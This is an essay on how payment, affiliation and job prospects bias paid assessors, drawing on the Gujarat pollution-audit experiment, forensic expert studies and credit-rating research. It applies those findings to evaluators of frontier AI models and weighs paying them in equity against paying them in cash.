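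Under the old rules, the reports were badly wrong. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the checkers found 59% above it. The auditors also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the checkers found only 19%. A reading just under the limit doesn't attract the regulator's attention, and it is more believable than a very low one.

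The new rules removed most of the false passes. The table below shows approximate figures for all pollutants together, based on the published estimates. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the checkers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
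| **Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really above it** | about 34% | about 8% |

About one in three passes was wrong when the plant chose and paid the auditor, compared with about one in twelve under the new rules. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the checkers put 14% there.

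Selection, the process that gave Petra her job, can't easily explain the improvement. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found that the same firm was stricter with plants that could not dismiss it than with plants that could.

It also seems unlikely that many of these auditors believed their own reports. An auditor who sincerely thought too well of his client would make errors of various sizes, and his readings wouldn't fall so often just under the limit. The checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. No plant would pay to look dirtier than it is, so this probably happened because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. Some auditors may have had no opinion about how much a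 plant polluted. The Gujarat results are therefore excellent evidence that the way assessors get their work and pay changes what they report, but weak evidence on whether it changes what they believe.

### What the plants did afterwards

The new rules led to lower pollution as well as more honest reports. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at plants under both sets of rules. Plants under the new rules had cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). The researchers left out plants that were also in another experiment with more frequent inspections, so that those inspections would not affect the comparison.

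The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports and act on them. More honest auditing might have changed nothing in a state where the regulator ignored violations.

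### Which part of the reform worked

The Gujarat experiment can't prove that evaluators should get their fees from a common pool, because it didn't test pooled pay alone. Every plant under the new rules got the pooled fee together with a new auditor and the possibility of a check. The fee was also nearly twice what plants usually paid, so the auditors had more money to do the work as well as a different paymaster. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that it helped, but they didn't assign it at random.

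They also give reasons to doubt that the parts would have worked separately. If the fee had come from a pool but nobody had checked the readings, a plant could have paid the auditor on the side. If the readings had been checked but plants had still chosen their auditors, a firm known for leniency would still have won more business. And an auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees could not have afforded to measure everything. Their argument that a pooled fee is necessary but not sufficient is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning and not on the experiment.

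The study also has some ordinary weaknesses. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, with similar shares under both sets of rules. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that tended not to file, the reduction in false passes shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and look cleaner than usual. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. In 2013 they did not know of any other reform, in any country, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they had little to compare their results with.

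### Does reputation keep paid assessors honest?

Many economists would expect paid assessors to be more honest than this evidence suggests. If an assessor passes bad products, people stop believing it and nobody will pay for its approval, so a firm that expects to be in business for decades should not sacrifice its credibility for one client's fee. Some accounting scholars similarly expect lawsuits and other forms of outside accountability to outweigh the temptation to please a client. Moore and colleagues reply that the two pressures are unlikely to balance exactly, because the client's displeasure is immediate and certain, while a lawsuit is distant and may never come.

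In Gujarat, reputation made things worse. Auditors gained business from a reputation for leniency, because the plants hired them and wanted to pass. The regulator had largely stopped believing the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The market for these audits survived because the law required plants to file a report whether or not anyone believed it. According to the argument from reputation, the market should have collapsed once the reports lost credibility.

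Credit ratings test whether concern for reputation stops payment from distorting judgement. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors can eventually see whether it was right, so the large, well-known agencies have a lot to lose. Some agencies charge the borrower, and others charge the investors who use the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency of each kind. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. If concern for reputation were enough to keep ratings accurate, the amount of business at stake should have made no difference.

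They also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. A business-oriented team issued the ratings, and an internal team monitored them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked under the same name and had the same reputation to protect, so the information needed for better ratings was apparently available inside the agency.

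Neither study assigned payment at random. Companies that bring an agency a lot of business may be harder to rate, and a monitoring team may have had better information. The findings count against the claim that reputation alone is enough, though ratings might have been much worse without it.

Reputation should work best when the people who rely on a verdict choose the assessor and find out fairly soon if the verdict was wrong. Rating agencies paid by borrowers don't meet the first condition, and neither did Gujarat's auditors. AI evaluation mostly meets neither condition. The company usually has a large say in who evaluates it, and if an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe, nothing may happen for years, or the harm may be impossible to trace to that model.

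AI evaluators have some reason to care what the public thinks. METR's donors would presumably lose interest if it became known for approving models too easily. A reputation for accuracy therefore matters more to AI evaluators than it did to the auditors in Gujarat. But a good reputation is of little use to an evaluator if no company gives it access.

### How much of this carries over to AI

In one respect, the laboratory results probably apply to AI better than the Gujarat results do. Judging the danger of an AI system is more like valuing E-Settle than like measuring dust in a chimney. Much of what METR's staff saw at Anthropic could be interpreted in several ways, and self-serving bias depends on that ambiguity. So we should expect more evaluators like Ruth in AI than among pollution auditors, and a bonus for honesty would not help them much.

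Ambiguity also makes it safer to soften a finding deliberately. Anyone with the right instrument can catch a pollution auditor who reports a false number, but nobody can prove a report false if an AI evaluator privately thinks a result is alarming and calls it "inconclusive". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding. This makes it hard to count such cases, let alone learn whether paid evaluators produce more of them.

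The checks may have been the most effective part of the Gujarat reform, and they are the hardest part to copy when assessing AI risk. A second team can catch an evaluator who made up results by repeating a scripted test on the same version of a model and comparing the scores. But it can't measure whether the model would have caused a catastrophe. Without a true answer to compare with, a bonus for accuracy would reward agreement with the second team, which may have the same ties.

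The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI risk assessment. In the laboratory a few dollars were at stake, while an AI company's employee may own shares worth millions. The larger sum may produce a much larger bias, but such a large and obvious interest may also put an evaluator and her colleagues on their guard in a way that a small commission does not. The laboratory subjects also faced no punishment for being wrong, whereas a professional can lose her career. Even the Gujarat figures come from an unusually bad system, in which audits often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include. Some AI evaluators probably do much better than those auditors did, even without reform.

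There may be no comparable experiment on AI evaluators. The people in these studies were auditors, students and others who had answered an advertisement, so the results may not apply to specialists in AI risk. Brundage and colleagues say it is urgent to explore ways of paying AI auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues list reducing political and ideological conflicts among evaluators as a subject for further research. Both groups could learn a lot about the size of the problem from an experiment that compared paid and unpaid evaluators on the same evidence.

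Researchers could run such an experiment without much difficulty. They could deliberately build a fault into some models and leave others sound, so that the right answer was known. They could give the same file of test results to a few hundred experienced evaluators and promise a random half of them a larger payment if the model is released. Each evaluator would write a report for the company and then give a confidential probability that the model was faulty, with a reward for accuracy. If the payment changed only the reports, the evaluators would be softening them. If it also changed the confidential probabilities, it would have changed the evaluators' beliefs. The researchers could also vary how clear the test results were, to measure how much of the bias depends on ambiguity, which the E-Settle and auditor experiments left open.

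## Whether affiliation distorts judgement without any payment

The advisers in the E-Settle experiment favoured their own side even on a flat fee, when a biased valuation earned them nothing extra. That suggests people can lose their impartiality just by joining a side, but the advisers were amateurs acting out a sale. Psychologists later ran a similar test on experienced professionals who thought they were doing a real job. The job was to judge how dangerous someone was, which is also closer to AI evaluation.

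### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Some American states can confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after he has served his sentence if they consider him too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence often bring in their own psychologists, who disagree despite reading much the same material. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a study of 23 Texas trials in which prosecution experts gave much higher scores for psychopathy than defence experts did. The lawyers may have picked experts who already leaned their way, as the AI company did with Petra, so the trials can't show that anyone's judgement changed.

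*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) ruled out that explanation by assigning the experts to sides at random. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests of risk. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts agreed in return to come back a few weeks later and score case files for an out-of-state justice system, for $100 a file. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back.

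Each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer before scoring anything. The lawyer was the same man each time and worked for the researchers, but he introduced himself to half the experts as a prosecutor and to the other half as a defence lawyer. A forensic psychologist's account, republished in RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), gives some of his script. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office took to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. All the experts then scored the same files from real past cases. Only four guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their results.

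The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for opinion than the Static-99R. It asks the expert to judge, for example, whether the offender is glib or superficially charming, and gives a total out of 40. The Static-99R relies mainly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores on both tests, but the gap was larger on the PCL-R. The table gives the gap as d, the difference between the two sides' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The d values come from Short, and the last row is calculated from them on the assumption that both sides' scores form bell curves of the same width.

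| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Room for opinion | More | Less |
| Effect size (d), smallest to largest | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a prosecution expert gives the higher score | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |

With no bias, that chance would be 50%. The PCL-R figures cover the three main cases. Some experts also scored a fourth offender with very few psychopathic traits, whose score could hardly go lower. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases according to RSOL Wisconsin, and in none according to Short.

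On the PCL-R, the two sides were about three points apart on average. Courts often hear one expert from each side, so the gaps between individual experts also matter. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time.

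Experts on the same side also disagreed a lot with each other. For one offender, prosecution scores ran from about 12 to 35 and defence scores from about 17 to 34. The researchers looked for traits, such as experience or attitudes to sex offenders, that distinguished the experts who had been swayed, and found none. So someone who knows which side hired an expert should adjust a little for that, but can't tell whether that particular expert was biased.

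### Does clearer evidence help?

The E-Settle experiment left open whether the bias shrinks when the evidence is firmer. The forensic results suggest that it does, since scores shifted more on the PCL-R, which leaves more room for opinion, than on the Static-99R. But the comparison is rough. With about 50 experts on each side, each effect size has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true effects behind the lower PCL-R figures and the higher Static-99R figures could easily be the same. Short also describes an experiment in which 25 experts assessed a police interview with a child. Their answers favoured whichever side had supposedly hired them, especially when the interview had no blatant flaws. This fits the same pattern, but each of the four groups had only about six experts.

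Assessors can present the same score in different ways. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders for the courts. According to the abstract of Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a Static-99R score that convey the lowest possible risk. An AI evaluator could similarly make a fixed test result look less worrying by choosing which older model to compare it with. The survey can't show whether defence work caused this preference or whether experts who already had it chose defence work.

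### How much of the effect is loyalty?

Murrie and colleagues paid experts on both sides the same, whatever scores they gave, but money could still have influenced them. In their report to the National Science Foundation, available on Grantome, they say the lawyer hinted at future paid work in both of his roles, so experts on each side may have hoped to please him. They may also have treated his remarks about offenders as information. The experiment is strong evidence that a professional can lean towards a side after one short meeting, but it can't show that loyalty alone was responsible.

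It also doesn't show whether the experts believed their scores, because nobody asked them for a second, confidential score. In later surveys, they all agreed that experts in their field were prone to this bias, but most thought they were fairly free of it themselves. Older experts suspected younger ones, and experts in public institutions suspected those in private practice. These answers seem to fit Ruth better than Imran, since Ruth doesn't know that her shares have affected her. But someone who had deliberately skewed a score would probably give the same answers.

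According to *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, being hired by one side can make experts feel part of a team, and they may unconsciously stress evidence that favours that side and disregard the rest. If the bias is unconscious, telling people to be impartial may not help much. Short had 38 people read a police interrogation and material from the defence, and reminded some that an expert witness has a duty to be impartial. The reminder didn't reduce the bias, though an experiment that small could have missed a modest benefit.

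Outside the laboratory, people also choose whom to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would assess defendants in death penalty cases. Of these, 140 would work for any of the prosecution, the defence and the court, 42 would work for none of them, and 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Those who refused all three opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any of them, so the psychologists available for these cases were less opposed to it than the profession as a whole.

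The same thing could happen in AI. Someone who thinks nobody should be building advanced AI may refuse to work inside an AI company, even as an outside evaluator.

### The hope of a job

An evaluator may also hope to work for the company she is judging. Credit ratings are useful for studying this because analysts at rating agencies often move to firms they have rated, and later events help show whether their ratings were right. Two studies of these analysts seem at first to contradict each other.

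*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. An improvement in a company's finances should make every agency more favourable, so it would not explain extra generosity from the analyst who is about to join the company. The paper found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and that these ratings became less informative. It found no sign that the same analysts inflated ratings of other firms, so it is unlikely that they were just optimists. However, an analyst who sincerely admires a company may both rate it highly and want to work there.

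Kempf (2019) found in *The Job Rating Game* that the prospect of a job can also make analysts more accurate. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who, between 2000 and 2009, rated securities built from bundles of loans. She measured each analyst's errors using corrections that a separate Moody's team later made to the ratings. About 27% of the analysts went on to a prestigious investment bank. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to get such a job than the average analyst rating similar products at the same time.

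Kempf thinks this is partly because analysts work harder when good work can lead to a better job. To test this, she used changes in the banks' hiring, which affected analysts' prospects regardless of their talent. She estimates that accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation.

She also found some favouritism. Being optimistic about a bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of getting a job there, though being optimistic in general didn't improve their prospects. ProMarket, describing an earlier version of the paper, adds that departing analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately just before they left.

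The two studies conflict mostly because they cover different job moves. Cornaggia and colleagues looked at analysts who joined firms they had rated. Most of Kempf's analysts joined banks they had not recently dealt with, and those banks had more reason to reward skill than favours. In her 2017 working paper, Kempf points to the same pattern in research on public officials. Tougher lawyers at the US financial regulator are more likely to get jobs at private law firms, while US patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them.

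AI evaluators are probably closer to the analysts in the first study. There are only a few leading AI companies, and an organisation like METR has assessed several of them, so an evaluator who wants to join one may well have judged it already. The benefit Kempf found also depends on employers being able to see who was accurate. AI evaluators often write reports as a team, and it may take years to learn whether a verdict was right. But a company can tell straight away whether an evaluator was easy to deal with.

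Kempf warns that a broad ban on analysts moving to banks would remove a reason for them to do good work, and says a ban limited to banks they had recently rated would do less harm. In AI, even the limited ban could rule out most of an evaluator's likely employers, which might discourage good people from becoming evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but as a way to protect companies' secrets. A period long enough to do that might also make evaluators think less about the company as their next employer.

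### Inspectors who stay on site

Embedded evaluators may also gradually come to see the company as their colleagues there do. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Their regular contact with staff helps them understand how a place really runs, but it may also make them reluctant to think badly of it.

Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that long contact with a firm harms judgement. Fracassi, Petry and Tate found in *Rating Analysts* (2016) that the longer analysts had covered a firm, the more optimistic and less accurate they became. The result supports moving inspectors to a new site every few years, before they grow too attached to one.

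When evaluators rotate, a new one may need months to learn a company's systems, and may depend on its staff for explanations during that time. Rotation also can't correct a bad system of appointments. Gujarat's old rules required auditors to rotate, and about a third of their passing results were still wrong.

The first embedded AI assessments were so short that familiarity can hardly have been a problem. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues now recommend continuous assessments, because AI systems change quickly. The evaluators could still rotate, as long as their stays overlapped enough for them to pass on what they had learned.

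### Do AI evaluators belong to the companies' world?

Some critics think that AI evaluators were too close to the companies before anyone gave them a desk there. One of these critics advises a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The critic's argument concerns METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute, and goes roughly like this:

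- Evaluators who share the companies' culture also share their biases, so they worry about the same failures and test for the same things.
- Evaluators with friends at the companies want their conclusions to look reasonable to those friends.
- Evaluators who might one day work for a company can damage their careers by criticising it.
- Staff at these three organisations share a culture, friends and career paths with the companies.
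- The three organisations are therefore not independent, and people are wrong to take their silence about human extinction as a sign that there is no emergency.

The point about careers has the best support, from the studies of rating analysts. The forensic experiment gives some indirect support to the point about friends. If 15 minutes with a lawyer can change an expert's scores, years of friendship could plausibly do more. But the forensic experts thought they had been hired to help one side of a case, whereas an AI evaluator's job is to check on the company. Some evaluators may take pride in finding what the company missed, which could make them judge it more harshly.

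The claim about culture is harder to assess. The critic's main evidence is a personal impression that people closer to AI companies find it less obvious that a dangerous project should stop until its developers prove it safe. Even if this is true, it may be because people who find it obvious don't take jobs near AI companies.

The facts about these three organisations partly support the critic. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, according to TIME. The AI Security Institute's website has described several of its leaders as having led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But having worked at a company doesn't show whether someone favours it. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. The charge of silence is also too strong for METR, which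 publicly warns that humanity could lose control of advanced AI.

People who disagreed with the critic replied that expertise in AI is scarce. Financial regulators similarly hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand how banks work. They also objected to guilt by association. They argued that people can live or work together and still disagree in public, so it would be fairer to criticise evaluators for particular decisions than for their associations. The critic answered that an association makes shared opinions more likely even if it doesn't prove them, and that outsiders have to use such evidence because the companies hide so much.

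The scarcity of experts is a good reason to put up with these ties, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The critic is right that a tie is evidence, but it is weak evidence about any one person, and nobody can tell from a list of former jobs and friendships how many dangers the evaluators have missed. The objection about particular decisions is strongest when outsiders can examine them, which they often can't if a report rests on confidential records.

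METR's record shows that an evaluator with ties can still find faults. Its three-week assessment of Anthropic found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But a company can fix a vulnerability and be glad to know about it, so reporting one puts little strain on a friendship, whereas telling friends that they should stop building their model would be much harder.

### Scoring the same evidence blind

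Researchers could test the critic's argument by giving the same evidence to evaluators with and without ties to AI companies. They would collect the results of some completed assessments, remove the company's name from half the copies, and decide at random who received which version. Each evaluator would then give a confidential probability that the model was dangerous. The average answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

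| | Company's name hidden | Company's name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with ties to the company | 40% | 30% |
| Evaluators without ties | 50% | 50% |

If the evaluators don't know whose model they are judging, loyalty can't explain the gap of 10 percentage points in the first column. That gap would have to come from a difference in outlook or knowledge, as the critic's claim about culture predicts. The tied evaluators' further drop of 10 points once they see the name would be the effect of allegiance. The second group, which has no ties, serves as a check on whether the name itself is useful information. If the company had a deserved reputation for good safeguards, these evaluators should also become less worried when they saw its name.

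It might be hard to find enough evaluators in a field with a few dozen organisations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest one in the forensic experiment, researchers would need about 23 people in each group. They would need about 64 for an effect size of 0.5 and about 175 for 0.3. They would need fewer evaluators if each person scored many files, some with names and some without.

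Evaluators might also recognise a model from the way it writes, so the researchers should ask them afterwards to guess which company built it. A gap between the groups wouldn't show which was right, since people without ties might worry too much or know too little. Including some models with built-in faults, as in the payment experiment proposed earlier, would help show which group judged more accurately.

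## Should internal evaluators be paid in shares or in cash?

AI companies have to pay their evaluators somehow, and they can't wait for an experiment to show how much shares affect judgement. Scholl's 2024 argument for paying them in cash goes roughly like this:

- Internal evaluators hold equity in the company whose models they assess.
- An alarm lowers the value of that equity, because it may lead the company to delay or cancel a model.
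- People with such a stake tend to judge the danger too mildly, or to report it too mildly.
- Paying evaluators in cash would remove the stake at an acceptable cost.
- AI companies should therefore pay evaluators in cash.

Research on investment advisers and on Gujarat's auditors gives decent support to the claim that a financial stake distorts judgement or reporting. It is less clear that raising an alarm always costs a shareholder money, or that paying evaluators in cash would remove the conflict of interest.

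### When an alarm costs a shareholder money

Shareholders lose money if their company causes a disaster, so paying evaluators in shares could make them more careful, depending on the kind of disaster.

Suppose an evaluator owns $3 million in shares and thinks the company should delay a model for six months. The delay would lower the share price by 10%, costing her $300,000. It would also remove a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would make her shares worthless. That is worth 1% of $3 million to her on average, or $30,000. As a shareholder, she would lose ten times as much from the delay as she would gain.

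If the same catastrophe killed a million people, a 1% chance of it would mean 10,000 deaths on average, and most people would accept a six-month delay to prevent them. But deaths outside the company affect its share price only indirectly, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. And because shares can't fall below zero, a shareholder loses the same amount in any disaster that ruins the company, whether it kills a hundred people or a million.

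In this example, the delay lowers the share price by 10%, so a shareholder would gain from it only if it removed more than a 10% chance of ruin. This threshold is the same however many shares she owns. If she had $30 million in shares, the delay would still be a bad deal for her, and she would have ten times as much money at stake.

Shares can give an evaluator a good reason to catch smaller failures. Suppose she holds $3 million in shares, and there is a 20% chance that a model will leak customers' data and halve the share price. If fixing the fault would lower the price by 2%, the repair costs her $60,000 but saves her $300,000 on average. Equity is therefore a fairly good incentive to catch faults that would hurt the company soon and visibly, but a bad one for catching rare catastrophes that mostly harm outsiders, the kind Scholl was worried about.

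One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* suggested making the people who control or finance AI development personally liable for the harm it causes, recalling that American banking law before the 1930s made bankers liable for twice the losses when a bank failed. If the catastrophe cost the evaluator $6 million instead of $3 million, preventing it would save her $60,000 on average, which is still a fifth of what the delay costs her.

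Nobody knows how much a delay would lower a company's share price. Scholl's assumption that equity would lose value is more plausible for a complete halt than for a delay of a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares in November. The restriction didn't ruin the company, though investors might have paid more without it. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits. An evaluator who expects this has a conflict of interest even if the price would hardly move.

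### How much of the conflict cash would remove

An evaluator paid only in cash loses no money when the company delays a model. But she can still lose her job for recommending the delay, and she still socialises with the people who built the model. The advisers in the E-Settle experiment favoured their own side even when paid a flat fee, so paying evaluators in cash might leave a lot of bias.

Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't affect the shares they already own. A researcher who moves into evaluation after several years at the company may own shares worth millions of dollars, and a new cash salary would barely change her interest in the share price. To remove that interest, the company would have to get her to sell her old shares as well as stop giving her new ones.

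The commenter who suggested personal liability also worried that an evaluator who took cash up front would no longer have a stake in how AI turns out. This seems wrong for the worst outcomes, because her salary won't protect her from a catastrophe. The objection makes more sense for ordinary failures like the data leak, which a cash-paid evaluator has less financial reason to prevent.

### The case for shares

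Greenblatt gave the best argument for equity, although he favoured cash. If an evaluator has as much to lose as her colleagues, her alarm is a costly signal, which is more believable because sending it costs her money. An engineer who hears that his model isn't safe to release may suspect that the evaluator is timid or dislikes the company. But he can't so easily accuse her of being careless with other people's money if she is about to lose $300,000 of her own.

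He also argued that evaluators with the same pay as everyone else seem like normal employees, while special pay could mark them as outsiders. Colleagues may listen to one of their own when they would ignore someone they saw as part of a rival camp of AI safety people. But an evaluator who feels at home in the company may be slower to see that its model is dangerous. People take sides easily, as the forensic experts did when they scored offenders for a lawyer they had just met.

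Scholl thought this argument had things backwards. Ideally, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then takes actions it chose in advance. He argued that if the outcome depends on how loyal she seems or how much money she sacrifices, the company's way of managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect risk management to work properly in practice, and pay has to suit the companies that exist. He added that predefined actions are hard to get right even under good conditions.

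Greenblatt's reply is partly convincing. A company can promise to postpone any model that reaches a certain score, but if a result is ambiguous, somebody still has to decide whether it counts, and the evaluator has to persuade people. In August 2026, for example, METR's staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own thresholds.

An evaluator's ability to persuade people is useful only if she raises the alarm. Shares may make her alarms more convincing, but they may also make them rarer and her silence less reassuring. Suppose, as in the earlier example with 1,000 models, that evaluators raise the alarm over 90% of unsafe models if they are paid in cash and 50% if they are paid in shares. If the company acts on 40% of the alarms from cash-paid evaluators, it stops 36 out of every 100 unsafe models. To stop as many with share-paid evaluators,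 it would have to act on 72% of their alarms.

With these rates, alarms from shareholders would have to be 1.8 times as likely to succeed as alarms from cash-paid evaluators for shares to match cash. If the company acted on more than 56% of the alarms from cash-paid evaluators, shares couldn't do better even if it acted on every alarm from a shareholder. If shares hardly affected judgement, and shareholders raised the alarm over 80% of unsafe models, their alarms would need to be only about an eighth more likely to succeed. Greenblatt was right to call both effects key questions, and nobody has measured either at an AI company.

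The strength of the signal also depends on who sends it. Greenblatt noted that losing money is a weaker signal from someone who plainly doesn't care about money, though not caring might itself make her more credible. A loss of $300,000 may not impress colleagues if she has another $50 million.

A company could get some of the benefit of a costly signal without paying evaluators in shares. An evaluator who threatens to resign over a model puts her salary and career at risk, and her colleagues know it. She would take that risk only after studying the evidence and deciding that the model was dangerous, whereas shares give her a reason to hope from the start that the model is safe.

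### What cash would cost

Scholl proposed all-cash pay only for people who assess risk. In 2024, one participant in the thread estimated the cost of paying everyone in cash. A thousand engineers and researchers earning up to $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity, would need an extra $600 million in cash a year. If 50 of the thousand assess risk, paying only them in cash would take an extra $30 million a year.

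Even that figure exaggerates the cost, because the company could sell the same shares to investors and use the money to pay its evaluators. One commenter argued that founders prefer to pay in equity because employees usually get a bad deal from it, which makes it cheaper than cash. Others pointed out that employees often sell their shares later, and that OpenAI could almost certainly have raised another $600 million a year.

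Pay at Anthropic has risen much since then. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reported that the company expected to record $23.7 billion in expenses for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, over an average of 2.1 years. That is about $11 billion a year, or roughly $2 million for each of its 5,300 employees. UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero* reported that the company had more than 600 open jobs, about 50 of them in safety. If safety staff make up the same proportion of the workforce, they number about 440, and replacing their stock units with cash would cost around $900 million a year.

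This estimate is very rough, since a company's open jobs may not resemble its existing staff. It is probably also too high for Scholl's purpose, because many safety researchers have no say in whether a model is fit for release. Covering 50 evaluators would cost about $100 million a year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, so it could afford either version.

Persuading evaluators to accept cash might be harder. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic let some shareholders, including current and former employees, sell shares for $25.91 each. The price in the public offering seven months later was $83. An evaluator who took $1 million in cash in April instead of shares at $25.91 would have missed a gain of about $2.2 million. She might well have asked to move to another team. The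 people who stayed would probably care less about money than average, which might be a good trait in an evaluator, but there might not be enough of them.

The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. One participant expected this to make it harder for people to move in and out of the role, but writing down who is responsible for judging each model seems useful whatever those people earn. Another participant would have been more comfortable if no technical or policy staff held equity, but doubted that the companies could afford it.

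Senior people are the hardest to cover with a rule that evaluators be paid in cash. Scholl guessed that company leaders were among those with the most influence over risk evaluation. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is one of its seven co-founders, each of whom has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. A 10% fall in the share price would cost him at least $2 billion, and paying his salary in cash would barely reduce that loss.

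### Prizes and shares that pay only if AI goes well

One of the more unusual proposals in the thread was to pay evaluators nothing until someone had credibly proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. Someone pointed out in reply that this would exclude good evaluators who need an income. Those who took the job anyway would be short of money, which would make them easier to influence. Anyone who works without proper pay may also be getting something else out of it, perhaps from someone with different aims.

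It would also be hard to tell who deserved the prize. If the company cancels a model because of an evaluator's warning, she can't prove that the model would have caused a catastrophe. If the company ignores her and she is right, the catastrophe may leave nobody to pay her. A prize could work for smaller questions with a clear answer, such as whether a model contains a fault that the company planted in it. But it would have to reward correct reports of safety as well as danger, because rewarding only reports of danger would encourage false alarms.

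Another proposal was "windfall equity", shares that pay out only if the company or the world produces AI that is safe and makes life massively better. Such shares would be worthless after a catastrophe, even if the company had made large profits beforehand. By contrast, an employee can sell ordinary shares while the danger is still growing.

Much would depend on the terms of the shares. Suppose an evaluator's windfall shares pay $10 million if her company succeeds. She thinks that releasing a model now has a 60% chance of ending well and a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. A delay would raise the chance of a good ending to 80%, which is worth another $2 million to her on average, so she has a strong financial reason to ask for it. But she gets nothing if the company cancels the project, so she would expect to make more money from a release with a 40% risk of catastrophe than from cancellation.

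Shares that paid out whichever company succeeded would reduce this problem, since she could still collect if her own employer stopped. But an evaluator with a mortgage would probably still prefer cash, because the payout would depend mostly on events she can't influence, and somebody would have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had made the world massively better.

### How AI companies pay evaluators in late 2026

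Scholl had heard in 2024 that company leaders and safety staff all received equity, and job listings from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI seemed to confirm it. None of these companies appears to have announced a switch to cash for evaluators since. Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Axios, described Anthropic's pay as standard across the company and non-negotiable, so evaluators there are unlikely to have a separate arrangement.

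Paying evaluators in shares can create a much larger conflict of interest at some companies than at others. An evaluator at Google DeepMind presumably gets shares in its parent company, Alphabet, and the price of those shares also depends on search and advertising. Delaying one AI model should therefore affect Alphabet's share price less than it would affect the share price of a company that sells little besides AI. The conflict is probably more severe at Anthropic and OpenAI.

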